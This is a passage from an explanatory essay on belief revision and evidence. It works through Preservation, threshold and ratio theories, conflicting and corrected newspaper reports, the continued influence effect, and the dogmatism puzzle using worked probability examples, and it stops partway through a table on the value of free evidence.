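Salow argues that you can't avoid the problem by having no beliefs about the number of tosses, as the stability theory recommends in the similar case of the doctor's patient. You would still believe that the coin is fair, and learning that there were at least a million tosses would be consistent with everything you believed. You would therefore have to go on believing that the coin was fair after 999,999 tails in a row.

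Salow's other example involves an everyday estimate rather than a game of chance. You pick up your suitcase and judge that it weighs about 15 kg. You know that your guesses are only roughly right, so you believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. Then you learn that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. This is consistent with your belief, but your guess was off by at least 2.5 kg, so it may well have been off by 3 kg or more. You should no longer be so sure that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg. This is easier to see if you learn instead that it weighs more than 17.99 kg.

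Suppose your errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. Your credence that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg starts at about 0.98 and falls to about 0.52 when you learn that it weighs more than 17.5 kg.

Salow allows that these examples might depend on vagueness or a subtle change of context. When you learn that there were at least 8 tosses, you may start to take long runs of tails more seriously. But the coin's probabilities give you a reason to do that, so a change of context would not show that you should have kept your belief. Preservation seems to be a good rule of thumb that fails when new evidence rules out all but the most extreme possibilities your belief allowed.

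### Theories without Preservation

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, propose a theory that gives up Preservation but keeps beliefs both probable and closed under logic. You list a question's possible answers from most to least probable, then add up their probabilities in that order until the total reaches a threshold. You believe that the true answer is one of those you have counted. If several answers are equally probable, you include either all of them or none. Statisticians do something similar when they report the most probable range for an unknown quantity.

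With the coin and a threshold of 0.99, you believe that it lands heads within seven tosses. If you see the first toss land tails, you then believe that it will land heads within the next seven, so you no longer rule out an eighth toss. With a threshold of 0.9995, you start by believing that there were fewer than 12 tosses, as in Salow's example. Once you learn that there were at least 8, you believe only that there were fewer than 19. In the lottery, all 1,000 tickets are equally likely to win, so you count them all as possible winners and don't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

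A weaker form of Preservation still holds. Learning something you already believed never makes you lose a belief, but it can make you gain one. Suppose you believe that the coin landed heads within seven tosses, and someone who watched tells you that it did. Your credence that it landed heads within six is now 126/127, or about 0.992, so you come to believe that too. This violates Inclusion, as the stability rule also does. Goodman and Salow think we should expect this, because what you had only inferred is now part of your evidence and can support further inferences.

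More surprisingly, evidence consistent with your beliefs can lead you to believe the opposite of what you believed before. Suppose a deck of cards is either an ordinary one, with a probability of 0.9, or a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. With a threshold of 0.85, you believe that it is ordinary. You then draw the ace of spades. This can happen with an ordinary deck, so it contradicts nothing you believe about whether the deck is ordinary. But it raises the probability of the trick deck from 0.1 to

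$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/52} \approx 0.852$$

You now believe that it is the trick deck. If you had also asked whether you would draw the ace of spades, you would have believed that you wouldn't, and drawing it would have contradicted that belief. So this case, like the newspaper one, may stop being a counterexample once we consider a more detailed question.

Lin and Kelly's theory compares possible answers only in pairs. You rule out an answer if some other answer is more than a certain number of times as probable, say four. In the example of the Ford, Sophia's credence that Alice owns it is six times her credence that neither colleague does, so she rules out "neither". Her credence that Alice owns it is only twice her credence that Bob does, so she leaves "Bob" open. After she talks to Alice, only "Bob" and "neither" remain. "Bob" is only three times as probable as "neither", so she no longer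 rules out "neither", and she stops believing that one of them owns the car. Evidence that only eliminates answers doesn't change the ratios between the rest, which makes it easy to update her beliefs to match her credences.

In the table, "running total" is Goodman and Salow's rule and "ratio" is Lin and Kelly's. The table assumes that any evidence rules out some answers completely and leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the others unchanged.

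| | Threshold | Strongest stable claim | Running total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are always closed under logic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs always have a high probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence consistent with your beliefs never removes one | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learning what you already believed never removes a belief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning what you already believed never adds a belief | No | No | No | Yes |

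Goodman and Salow regard the "No" in the ratio column's second row as the main defect of Lin and Kelly's theory. Before drawing a card, you might ask both whether the deck is ordinary and which card you will draw. The trick deck has a probability of 0.1, while each combination of the ordinary deck and a particular card has a probability of only about 0.017. If you rule out any answer when another is more than five times as probable, you rule out all 52 combinations and believe that you have the trick deck, even though your credence in that is only 0.1. With enough kinds of card in the ordinary deck, you could believe something as improbable as you like. The objection is serious because a person who acted on such a belief would nearly always be wrong.

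Lin and Kelly could answer that you should ask only whether the deck is ordinary. But then drawing the ace of spades changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers without eliminating either, and the theory loses some of its good properties. In particular, it too allows you to switch from believing that the deck is ordinary to believing that it is the trick deck.

Asking a more detailed question doesn't always prevent such reversals. Suppose you are about to toss a fair coin 100 times and watch each toss. You believe it won't land heads more than 90 times, which is overwhelmingly probable. If the first toss lands tails, a total of 49 heads becomes more probable than a total of 51, though both are still possible. The only natural question detailed enough to prevent this is which exact sequence of heads and tails will come up. But every sequence is equally likely, so if you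 ask that question, you can't even believe that there will be 90 heads or fewer.

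## When a newer report contradicts an older one, which should be believed?

The AGM postulate of Success requires you to believe whatever you have just learned. If you count each newspaper report as something you have learned, and you read in the *Times* that Arsenal won and then in the *Guardian* that they did not, you end up believing the *Guardian*. If you had read them in the other order, you would have believed the *Times*. Some people defend this on the grounds that the most recent information is the most reliable. It often is, but only because a later reporter has usually had more time to check, or because the world has changed since the earlier report.

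### Weighing two reports

Suppose you start with even odds on whether Arsenal won, and that each paper is right 98 percent of the time, whatever the result. To conditionalize on a report, you can multiply your odds by a single ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{Arsenal won})}{\Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{Arsenal did not win})}$$

When the *Times* reports a win, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.02 = 49, so your odds become 49 to 1 and your credence 0.98. When the *Guardian* denies it, the ratio is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, as long as the two papers make their mistakes independently. Your odds return to 1 to 1 and your credence to 0.50. You have as much reason to trust one paper as the other, whichever you read second, so you should suspend judgement.

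When two equally good reports contradict each other, your credence returns to what it was before you read either. If you had given Arsenal a 0.75 chance of winning, you would return to 0.75, not 0.50.

If the later paper is right only 80 percent of the time, its denial divides your odds by 4, from 49:1 to 12.25:1. That leaves a credence of about 0.92, so you may well still believe that Arsenal won. To make you as confident that they didn't win as you had been that they did, a single later report would have to come from a source that makes only one mistake in 2,402 reports.

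Now suppose that the weaker paper came first. It is an early edition printed before the final whistle, and the better paper came out the next morning. The early edition reports a win, the morning paper denies it, and your credence in a win ends at about 0.08. You should believe the newer report here, but your credence would be the same if you had read the morning paper first. The date matters only because it is evidence of how each report was written.

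### Corrections

The later report might be the *Times*'s own correction. If the *Times* says only that it mixed up two matches and doesn't know who won this one, its first report is no longer evidence of who won, and your credence returns to 0.50.

A correction usually also gives the right result. The correction and the original report are not independent, because the paper printed the correction after finding out something about the original. Suppose the *Times* corrects half of the results it gets wrong and mistakenly "corrects" 1 in 10,000 of those it gets right. A correction is then 5,000 times as likely if Arsenal did not win as if they did. Your odds on a win fall from 49:1 to 49:5,000, which lowers your credence from 0.98 to about 0.01. If an equally accurate rival paper had denied the win instead, your credence would have fallen only to 0.50.

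The absence of a correction is also evidence. On the same figures, if the time for one has passed and the *Times* hasn't printed one, your odds double to about 98 to 1.

This depends on why the paper prints corrections. If pressure from the club's owner made it as likely to withdraw an accurate report as an inaccurate one, a correction would be no evidence that the report was wrong, and your credence should stay at 0.98.

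### Copied and hand-picked reports

Suppose that after the *Times* reports a win, two other papers deny it, and each of the three is right 98 percent of the time. If all three are independent, your credence in a win falls to 0.02. But if the second paper to deny it copied the first, it would have printed the same thing whatever the result, so your credence stays at 0.50, where the first denial left it. Often you won't know whether it copied. If you think there is an even chance that it did, your credence should be 0.34, which is much closer to 0.50 than to 0.02.

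A copied report is also only as reliable as its source. If the *Guardian* took its result from a fan's website that is right 80 percent of the time, its denial deserves the same weight as one from the website, however careful the *Guardian* is when it sends its own reporter.

Someone may also have picked out the later report *because* it disagrees. Salow thinks you can reasonably keep your belief in this case, because choosing reports this way turns up false ones most of the time, and nobody chose your original report like that.

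We can check this with numbers. Suppose a friend who supports Chelsea searches 100 independent papers for one that denies the win, and would show you just one however many she found. If Arsenal did not win, she is practically certain to find one. If they did win, the chance that at least one paper got it wrong is still

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Her success hardly distinguishes the two cases, so your credence falls only from 0.98 to about 0.977. If she had only ten papers to search, it would fall to about 0.90. So you need to know how many papers she searched, and she is unlikely to mention that.

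Salow also considers someone who reads every paper and so will eventually come across a mistaken one. By then she may have read enough accurate ones to keep her belief. After three reports of a win, for example, her odds are 117,649 to 1, and a single denial lowers them only to 2,401 to 1.

### When the world has changed

Sometimes two reports only seem to conflict. On Monday the *Times* reports that Arsenal are top of the league, and on Thursday the *Guardian* reports that they are second. If Chelsea played on Wednesday and won, both papers may be right.

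The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguish *revision*, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which brings information up to date when the world has changed. They argue that update needs its own theory. Most changes to databases are updates. For example, a clerk who enters a 5 percent rise in Joe's salary isn't saying that the old figure was a mistake.

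Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, sets out their best-known example. You look into a badly lit room and see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and you can't tell which. You then send in a robot to put the book on the floor if it isn't there already. Afterwards you know that the book is not on the table. This is consistent with what you believed before, so under AGM you add it to your beliefs and conclude that the magazine is on the table. That is absurd, because the magazine may have been on the floor all along, and moving the book would not have put it on the table.

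To update properly, you take each possibility separately and ask what the robot would have done to it. The conclusion about the magazine would be right if nobody had touched anything and someone with a torch had told you that the book was on the floor:

| What you could have been looking at | After the robot has acted | After the report from the person with the torch |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the table, magazine on the floor | Both on the floor | Ruled out |
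| Magazine on the table, book on the floor | No change | No change |

If you started with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, your credence that the magazine is on the table should stay at 0.5 in the first case and rise to 1 in the second. You learn in both cases that the book is not on the table, but it may have moved only in the first.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed postulates for update, but Aravanis shows that these don't exclude the absurd answer. The postulates let you decide which outcome is closest to each starting point, so you could decide that moving the book would put the magazine on the table. Aravanis therefore adds a condition that a change must not affect anything unrelated to the new information.

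Update also carries forward every possibility you started with, so it never uses the new state of the world to rule out an old one. Suppose Monday's paper has Arsenal top of the league and Thursday's puts them fifteen points behind the leaders. No club could fall that far in three days, so one of the two papers must be wrong. A person following the update rule would instead conclude that Arsenal had been top and had somehow collapsed. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions. It represents time explicitly, and shows that both revision and update can then fit into one framework. This seems the better approach, because if you keep "Arsenal were top on Monday" apart from "Arsenal are top on Thursday", you can work out which claim each report bears on, and conditionalization needs no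 special rule for change.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, questions whether revision and update are as different as people think. In Bonanno's account, when you accept a new claim, you come to believe whatever you already believed would be so if that claim were true. Revision and update then differ only in how strictly they apply two conditions. But the difference still matters to someone in front of the dark room. She can't say what would be so if the book were on the floor until she knows whether the robot has been inside.

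If you want to know how things stand now, you have a good reason to prefer the newer report, because older ones go out of date. Suppose the leading club loses its place in one week out of five. A week after the *Times* put Arsenal top, your credence that they are still there should be only about 0.78, even if you have seen no other paper and the *Times* was as reliable as ever. This reason for preferring newer reports doesn't apply to match results, which don't change from week to week.

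### Does the order matter?

If you conditionalize, it makes no difference which of two pieces of evidence you learn first. After both, you have ruled out every possibility that conflicts with either, and you would have ruled out the same ones in the other order:

$$\Pr(A \mid E \cap F) = \Pr(A \mid F \cap E)$$

With the two equally good papers, your credence in a win starts and ends at 0.50 whichever you read first. In between, it rises to 0.98 if you start with the *Times* or falls to 0.02 if you start with the *Guardian*.

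The order of two conflicting reports is irrelevant only if you would learn the same things in either order. If the *Guardian*'s reporter had seen the *Times*'s story, checked it and then denied it, her denial would carry more weight than one she wrote without seeing it, so the order would be part of the evidence.

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence fits this pattern if you record how strongly each piece of evidence favours a conclusion and multiply your odds by that. Order can seem to matter if you record only the credence you end up with each time. Suppose one glimpse of a car leaves you with a credence of 0.85 that it was red, and a second leaves you at 0.60. If the glimpses came in the other order and left you with the same two figures, you would finish at 0.85 instead. But the glimpses can't have been equally informative in both orders, because a glimpse that lowers your credence from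 0.85 to 0.60 is evidence against red, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 is evidence for it.

The result of repeated categorical revision can depend on the order in which you read the reports. Suppose two papers report that Arsenal won, a third denies it, and all three are equally good and independent. Your credence in a win should be 0.98 whichever you read last. But if you revise your belief to match each paper in turn, you end up believing the last one you read, regardless of the other two. Your earlier belief that Arsenal won did not include how many papers supported it.

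The order of reports can matter even when they don't conflict. Suppose you believe that neither Arsenal nor Tottenham won, then learn that Arsenal did, and later that Tottenham did. The second report contradicts only your belief about Tottenham. But AGM doesn't specify how to revise your beliefs a second time, so it also lets you return to your old belief that Arsenal didn't win. If you did this whichever report came first, you would always end up believing that only the club you heard about last had won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists finding better ways to represent repeated changes as one of the much discussed topics in the field.

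Part of the trouble comes from treating a report's contents as what you learn. Strictly, you learn from the *Guardian* only that it reports a draw. You can accept that without accepting that there was a draw, and it is compatible with the *Times* having reported a win. If you keep the reports themselves among your beliefs, as Kyburg does in the evidential corpus, you can work out your view of the match afresh from all of them, and it won't matter which came first.

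### Refusing new information

Theories that drop Success allow a person to reject what she has just heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls them *non-prioritized* because they don't automatically give new information priority over old. Hansson's *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (1999) reviews those that existed by then.

In a simple version, you protect a core of beliefs and reject anything that contradicts it. If a newspaper reports that Arsenal earned four points for their win, you reject this because you know a win is worth three. In another version, you add the new claim to your old ones and then remove whatever you must to restore consistency, which could be the new claim, an old one or both. You may also accept part of what you hear. *Choice revision* (Zhang, 2019) develops a theory of this kind, in which the new information is a set of claims and you need not accept all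 of them. For example, you might believe the *Guardian*'s report that Arsenal's goalkeeper was injured but doubt the score it gives.

These theories allow sensible responses that AGM excludes, but you still need a way to choose between them. Protecting a core of beliefs works for the rules of football, but doesn't help with the result of a match, which is neither beyond question nor unimportant. Most theories give every belief the same status, but Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj, in *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases*, separate what a person observes or is told from her general knowledge. That could stop her from dropping an observation to save a generalisation, but it doesn't help you choose between your two newspaper reports, because you were told both.

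The credences do provide an answer. Suppose, whatever the other problems with thresholds, that you believe a claim about the match when your credence in it is at least 0.9:

| What you read after the *Times* reports a win | Credence in a win | What you believe |
|---|---|---|
| A denial from an equally good paper | 0.50 | Neither |
| A denial from a paper that is right 80 percent of the time | 0.92 | Arsenal won |
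| The *Times*'s own correction | 0.01 | Arsenal did not win |
| A denial that your friend picked from 100 papers | 0.98 | Arsenal won |

You would not get these results by always accepting the latest report or by always rejecting it. Always picking one of the two papers would also be wrong, because in the first row you should side with neither.

### What people do with corrected reports

People often keep using a report after reading and understanding a correction to it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect* and usually study it with a story about a warehouse fire.

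In an early version, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and later read that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. One of these groups read the correction on the next page, and the other read it as the twelfth message. The third group, a control, learned at the start that the closet was empty. The students then wrote down what they remembered, did something else for ten minutes and answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

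| Average number per student | Correction at once | Correction later | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to the paint or gas cylinders | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

Forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Everyone who read the correction later remembered it, as did 91 percent of those who read it immediately, and the results were much the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who had forgotten it.

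The experiment also tests whether order matters. The two correction groups read essentially the same messages, with the correction in a different place, so they should have reached the same view if they conditionalized. The two groups did not differ significantly. Johnson and Seifert had reason to expect a difference, because students who read the correction late had more time to explain the smoke and the explosions by the gas cylinders, and might not have undone all those explanations afterwards. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also always put the correction after the mistake, and varied only the delay between them.

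The answers don't prove that the students still believed the gas cylinders were there. Someone who is asked what *could* have caused an explosion may mention a possibility she thinks unlikely. She may also doubt the correction, in which case it would be reasonable to give the first report some weight.

Simply reading about gas cylinders may also bring them to mind. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the task online. In their first experiment, with 78 people, those who read a correction referred to the paint and gas less often than those who read none. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes two later experiments in which the control group never saw the false report but did read the correction, which mentions the paint and the cylinders. This group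 referred to the paint and cylinders as often as people who had read both the report and the correction.

Laurent and colleagues then repeated Johnson and Seifert's 1994 version of the study, the best known, with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four explanations. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave an average of 21.7 points out of 60 to explanations based on the false report, and those who had never read it gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (*d* = 0.69), with a plausible range of 0.08 to 1.29. This was less than half of the 1.52 in the original study. The effect seems to be real but smaller than the original study suggested.

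How often people still refer to a false report after remembering its correction varies a good deal with the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 50 and 81 percent of people who read about a warehouse fire, depending on the wording of the correction, remembered the correction and still referred to the false report at least once. For a story about a van crash, the figure was 18 to 25 percent.

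Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, false information still had a small effect after it was corrected, with a correlation of −0.05, or a *d* of about 0.1. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original mistake, which fits the calculation in which the *Times*'s own correction outweighs a rival's denial. They worked less well when the mistake came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. The finding about delay goes against Johnson and Seifert's result and draws on far more participants.

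A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how easily such averages mislead. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, not successful. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects that this average combined how far people moved away from a false belief after a correction (counted as positive) with how much of the belief remained (counted as negative). He compares this to someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, but the diet did not fail. When Simmons separated the two measures, the effect was *d* = 0.48 for correction and *d* = 0.39 for persistence. He warns against quoting even these figures, because the studies behind them differ so much.

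Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer other critics who made the same objection. They say they never claimed corrections have no effect, and they put the effect at 0.39. They combined the two measures partly because only 28 percent of the experiments reported both. They also suspect that each measure alone may be exaggerated, because researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail, and researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persists. That is a fair worry, but an average near zero still doesn't mean that people ignored the corrections. Both sides' figures suggest that people typically move part of the way back.

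Readers may stop there because nothing else explains the explosions once the gas cylinders are ruled out. In a further paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause for what happened in the story, but not when the story only mentioned it in passing. If readers fall back on the discredited explanation because they lack another, a correction should work better when it offers one. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this by telling some readers that the fire was arson, but their data were inconclusive on whether this helped more than a correction alone.

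## Does treating a matter as settled justify ignoring evidence or ending the search for it?

The *dogmatism puzzle* is an argument that knowing something justifies ignoring evidence against it. Suppose you know from the *Times* that Arsenal won. If they did win, any paper that reports a draw is wrong. So it seems you know, before you open another paper, that a report of a draw would mislead you, and you may as well decide now to ignore it. Few people think this is a sensible way to treat newspapers, but the mistake is surprisingly hard to find. Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman (1973) put it into print in *Thought, Selections*.

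### The argument

Kripke's own version appeared only in 2011, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) goes through it premise by premise. If A is a person and p is something she knows, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If A knows p, knows that p entails q, and concludes q on that basis, then she knows q.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
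3. A knows p, and she also knows premise 2.
4. So A knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
5. If A knows that a certain type of action leads to some consequence, and she wishes above all to avoid that consequence, she should resolve now never to act in that way.
6. So A should resolve not to let any evidence against p influence her.

In premise 5, the type of action is coming to doubt or deny p because of later evidence, and the consequence is losing a true belief or gaining a false one. Kripke illustrates the premise with a man who knows that someone will shoot him if he opens the door, and who can reasonably resolve not to open it. Premise 1 also looks safe. It is a closure rule, but it concerns only what follows from a single claim, so the small risks that create the preface paradox cannot add up.

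One response is to accept the conclusion. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* argues that there may be nothing wrong with being dogmatic about what you know, if all you want is to avoid losing true beliefs and gaining false ones. It distinguishes what a person should do given the facts from what she should do given what she is aware of. If Bernadette is gravely ill and the cup in front of her contains a cure, then given the facts she should drink it, even if she has no idea what is in it. Perhaps A should ignore the evidence only in that sense. But the paper concedes that the argument also works in the other sense for anyone who knows that she knows p. And a policy of ignoring evidence against what you know is hard to follow safely. If the *Times* had misprinted the score, you would still have thought you knew that Arsenal won, and following the policy would have kept you from correcting the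 mistake.

### Harman's reply

Harman's version of the puzzle concerns evidence that has already arrived. If I know that any evidence against p is misleading, and "I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading", then I can disregard any evidence against p that I encounter.

In one of his cases, a library detective sees Tom, whom she knows well, hide a book under his coat and walk out. Later Tom's mother testifies that he was thousands of miles away at the time and has an identical twin, Buck. Buck doesn't exist, and everyone at the hearing knows the mother is a pathological liar. The detective is back at her post and hears none of this, so she still knows Tom stole the book. But if someone told her only what the mother had said, she would no longer be justified in believing that he stole it.

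According to Harman, the argument overlooks how getting the evidence can change what someone knows. Before the detective hears about Buck, she knows that any such story would be misleading. Once she hears it, she no longer knows that Tom stole the book, so she no longer knows that the story is misleading and can't dismiss it on that ground. In the same way, you may know now that if the *Guardian* reports a draw, it is wrong. But you could never use this knowledge, because you would lose it as soon as you learned that the *Guardian* had reported one. Roy Sorensen calls such knowledge "junk".

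The reply works only if evidence can destroy knowledge by making the known claim less probable. It therefore isn't available to someone who thinks that knowledge requires a probability of 1 and that people learn only by conditionalization.

### Evidence too weak to change your mind

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that Harman's reply covers only evidence strong enough to destroy the knowledge. Ye (2015) gives an example in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*. You read in the *Guardian* that team A won a basketball game, and your credence in this is 0.9. Then you see that the *Times*, which in this example is reliable but much less so than the *Guardian*, reports that team B won. Your credence falls to 0.8. If that is still high enough for you to know that team A won, you also know that the *Times* report is misleading, and it is unclear why you should have lowered your credence at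 all.

Lasonen-Aarnio calls the principle behind this question *Entitlement*: if you know some evidence is misleading, you may ignore it. She argues that people who accept Harman's reply must reject Entitlement, although it sounds bizarre to say that you must take account of evidence you know is misleading.

Ye rejects the view that you can ignore evidence against what you know. In her main example, your friend Philip is a champion swimmer, so you know that he won't drown today. Seeing him go into the gym for a swim is very slight evidence that he will drown, since he couldn't drown while swimming if he had stayed at home. You know that this evidence is misleading, but it still makes his drowning a little more probable. If you also knew that the tiles were slippery and that chemicals in the water were making people dizzy, you might well tell him to be careful while still knowing that he would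 be fine, and this warning makes sense only if the evidence still counts.

Ye contrasts this with a friend who tells you he is ill when you know he is drunk. You have learned something about the source, so his word no longer makes it more likely that he is ill. But knowing that evidence points to a false conclusion doesn't show that anything is wrong with its source.

Sometimes it may lead you to find something wrong, though. In the basketball case, you might wonder how the *Times* got the result wrong and conclude that one of its few dishonest reporters wrote the story. Ye says you still couldn't go all the way back to 0.9, because you can't be certain of that explanation. You may not be able to go back at all. Suppose that after reading both papers you give a probability of 0.6 to the dishonest reporter having written the story. If he did, the story is worthless as evidence and your credence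 should be 0.9. If someone else wrote it, suppose your credence should be 0.65. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8, which was already your credence. If you allowed for dishonest reporters when you first lowered your credence, you can't count that possibility again.

It may still seem perverse to lower your credence in something you know, since you can work out that the lower credence is less accurate. Ye replies that this reasoning proves too much. If you know p, you can also work out that a credence of 1 would be the most accurate of all, so you should be certain of everything you know. She thinks that would leave us knowing very little. (Levi, who equates full belief with certainty, would be less troubled.)

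### Deciding in advance

Kripke pointed out that his argument is about a resolution you make before you see the *Guardian* report, while you still know that Arsenal won. Harman explains why you would have to take the report seriously after reading it, but a dogmatist could treat that as a good reason not to read it.

In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor distinguishes intending to read the evidence and disregard it from intending to avoid it, perhaps by hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep it away from you.

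Beddor uses a puzzle from Gregory Kavka to explain what is wrong with intending to disregard evidence. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it seems you can't rationally form the intention.

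Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational. If Harman is right, it would be irrational to disregard the *Guardian* after reading it. You can work that out today, so it would be irrational to intend today to disregard it.

This seems right about the resolution in Kripke's conclusion, but it doesn't show what is wrong with avoiding the evidence. To cancel your subscription to the *Guardian*, or take a pill that will stop you from changing your mind, you only have to act now on something you know, not plan to reason badly later.

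### Salow's dilemma

Salow restates the argument to show what this kind of dogmatist needs. He puts it in terms of justified belief and drops the word "misleading", since people often agree that a statistic is misleading while disagreeing about the conclusion it is supposed to support. Suppose you care only about being right about p, you believe p, and you believe you would give it up if you met strong evidence against it. Then you believe that meeting such evidence would make you lose a true belief.

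To get from there to a decision, you need a principle about how to choose, and an obvious one is that you should choose the option you justifiably believe would turn out better. This gives you a reason to leave the *Guardian* unread only if you believe that reading it *would* overturn your belief that Arsenal won. But if you already believed that it contained strong evidence against an Arsenal win, you shouldn't still believe that they won.

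The dogmatist therefore needs a principle that applies when you only think the evidence might be there:

> *Weak Dominance*: choose B if you are justified in believing that it will turn out no worse than A and might turn out better.

Reading the *Guardian* will either leave your belief unchanged, which is no better than not reading it, or make you give up a belief you take to be true, which is worse. So Weak Dominance implies that you shouldn't read it.

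Salow's reply depends on whether Preservation is true. Suppose first that it is, so that evidence consistent with everything you believe never gives you a reason to drop a belief. Anything you think you might learn must be consistent with what you believe, so you could keep all your beliefs after learning it. You therefore have no reason to avoid it.

This fits the newspaper case, since someone who trusts the *Times* about the match also expects another good paper to agree with it, and so has no reason to fear reading the *Guardian*. Salow makes the same point about an example from Sorensen, who believes his car is where he parked it but would stop believing this if his friend Doug told him it was gone. If Sorensen thinks Doug might say so when the car is still there, it is unclear why he would trust Doug. Salow compares the dogmatist to a schoolyard bully because neither is self-assured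 enough. If the dogmatist really stood by his belief, he wouldn't be afraid to read another newspaper.

The expectation is a little less secure than the belief it rests on. If each paper is right 99 times in 100 and your credence that Arsenal won is 0.99, your credence that the *Guardian* reports a win is about 0.98. Someone might therefore believe that Arsenal won but leave open that the *Guardian* reports something else. Preservation rules out that combination, so if the combination is reasonable, we need the second part of the reply.

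Suppose, then, that Preservation is false, as the suitcase example suggests. You believe that your suitcase weighs less than 18 kg, but you would stop believing this if you learned that it weighs more than 17.5, as you think it might. Weak Dominance now really does require you to stay away from the scales, which is absurd. Salow proposes to replace it:

> *Conditional Dominance*: choose B if you are justified in believing that, *if one of the two turns out better*, it will be B.

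The two principles look like the same rule, and when Preservation holds they nearly always agree. But they can differ, for example when you choose between 100 dollars for certain and a bet that pays 100 dollars if David Hume died before 1800. You believe that he did, so you believe the two options are worth the same, and Weak Dominance gives you no reason to prefer either. But if they turn out not to be worth the same, the certain 100 dollars must be the better option, so under Conditional Dominance you should choose it, which is sensible.

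In the suitcase example, finding out whether the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg affects your belief that it weighs less than 18 kg only if it does weigh more than 17.5 kg. So the question is whether you would be better off keeping your belief if the suitcase were that heavy. You don't believe you would, because your guess would have been badly out and the suitcase may well weigh 18 kg or more. The dogmatist's mistake is to judge the loss of the belief from your present view that it is true, instead of on the supposition that you have found strong evidence against it.

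Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, places the mistake earlier in the argument, in the claim that A knows that all evidence against p is misleading. Suppose Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She also thinks that if her reliable friend Bobbie told her later today that the exam was off, it would be off. So she doesn't believe that all evidence against there being an exam would be misleading, and Simpson argues that she isn't in a position to know it either.

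That is a fair description of Elena, but "any evidence against the exam is misleading" can mean two things. The first is that *either* Bobbie won't say the exam is off *or* she will be wrong. This follows from there being an exam, so Elena can hardly deny it while believing that there is one. The second, which Elena can deny, is that *if* Bobbie says the exam is off, she will be wrong. Salow relies on the same distinction, which lets us reject the dogmatist's conclusion without giving up the closure rule.

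Salow's principle removes a reason for not looking, but it doesn't always supply a reason to look. It does when the evidence would settle whether p is true, because you believe such evidence will change your mind only if p is false, and then it would replace a false belief with a true one. A report that would merely leave you in doubt doesn't give you the same reason, since supposing you see it, you aren't sure whether your belief is true or false. Salow compares this to deciding which horse to back when you don't believe of any horse that it will win, and probabilities help with that kind of choice.

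### What a free test is worth

In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to the evidence they use. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers its expected value, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

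Suppose your credence that Arsenal won is 0.99, and a friend offers you a bet in which she pays you $1 if they won and you pay her $50 if they didn't. Taking the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $50 = $0.49. Declining it has a value of $0, so you should take it.

But before you answer, you can glance at a football app on your phone. If Arsenal failed to win, there is a 90 percent chance that the app contradicts the *Times*. If they won, there is a 1 percent chance that it does so by mistake. Call a contradiction an alarm. The table divides the expected value of each choice between the two things you might see:

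| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of seeing this | 0.0189 | 0.9811 | 1 |
| Your credence in a win afterwards | 0.52 | 0.999 | |
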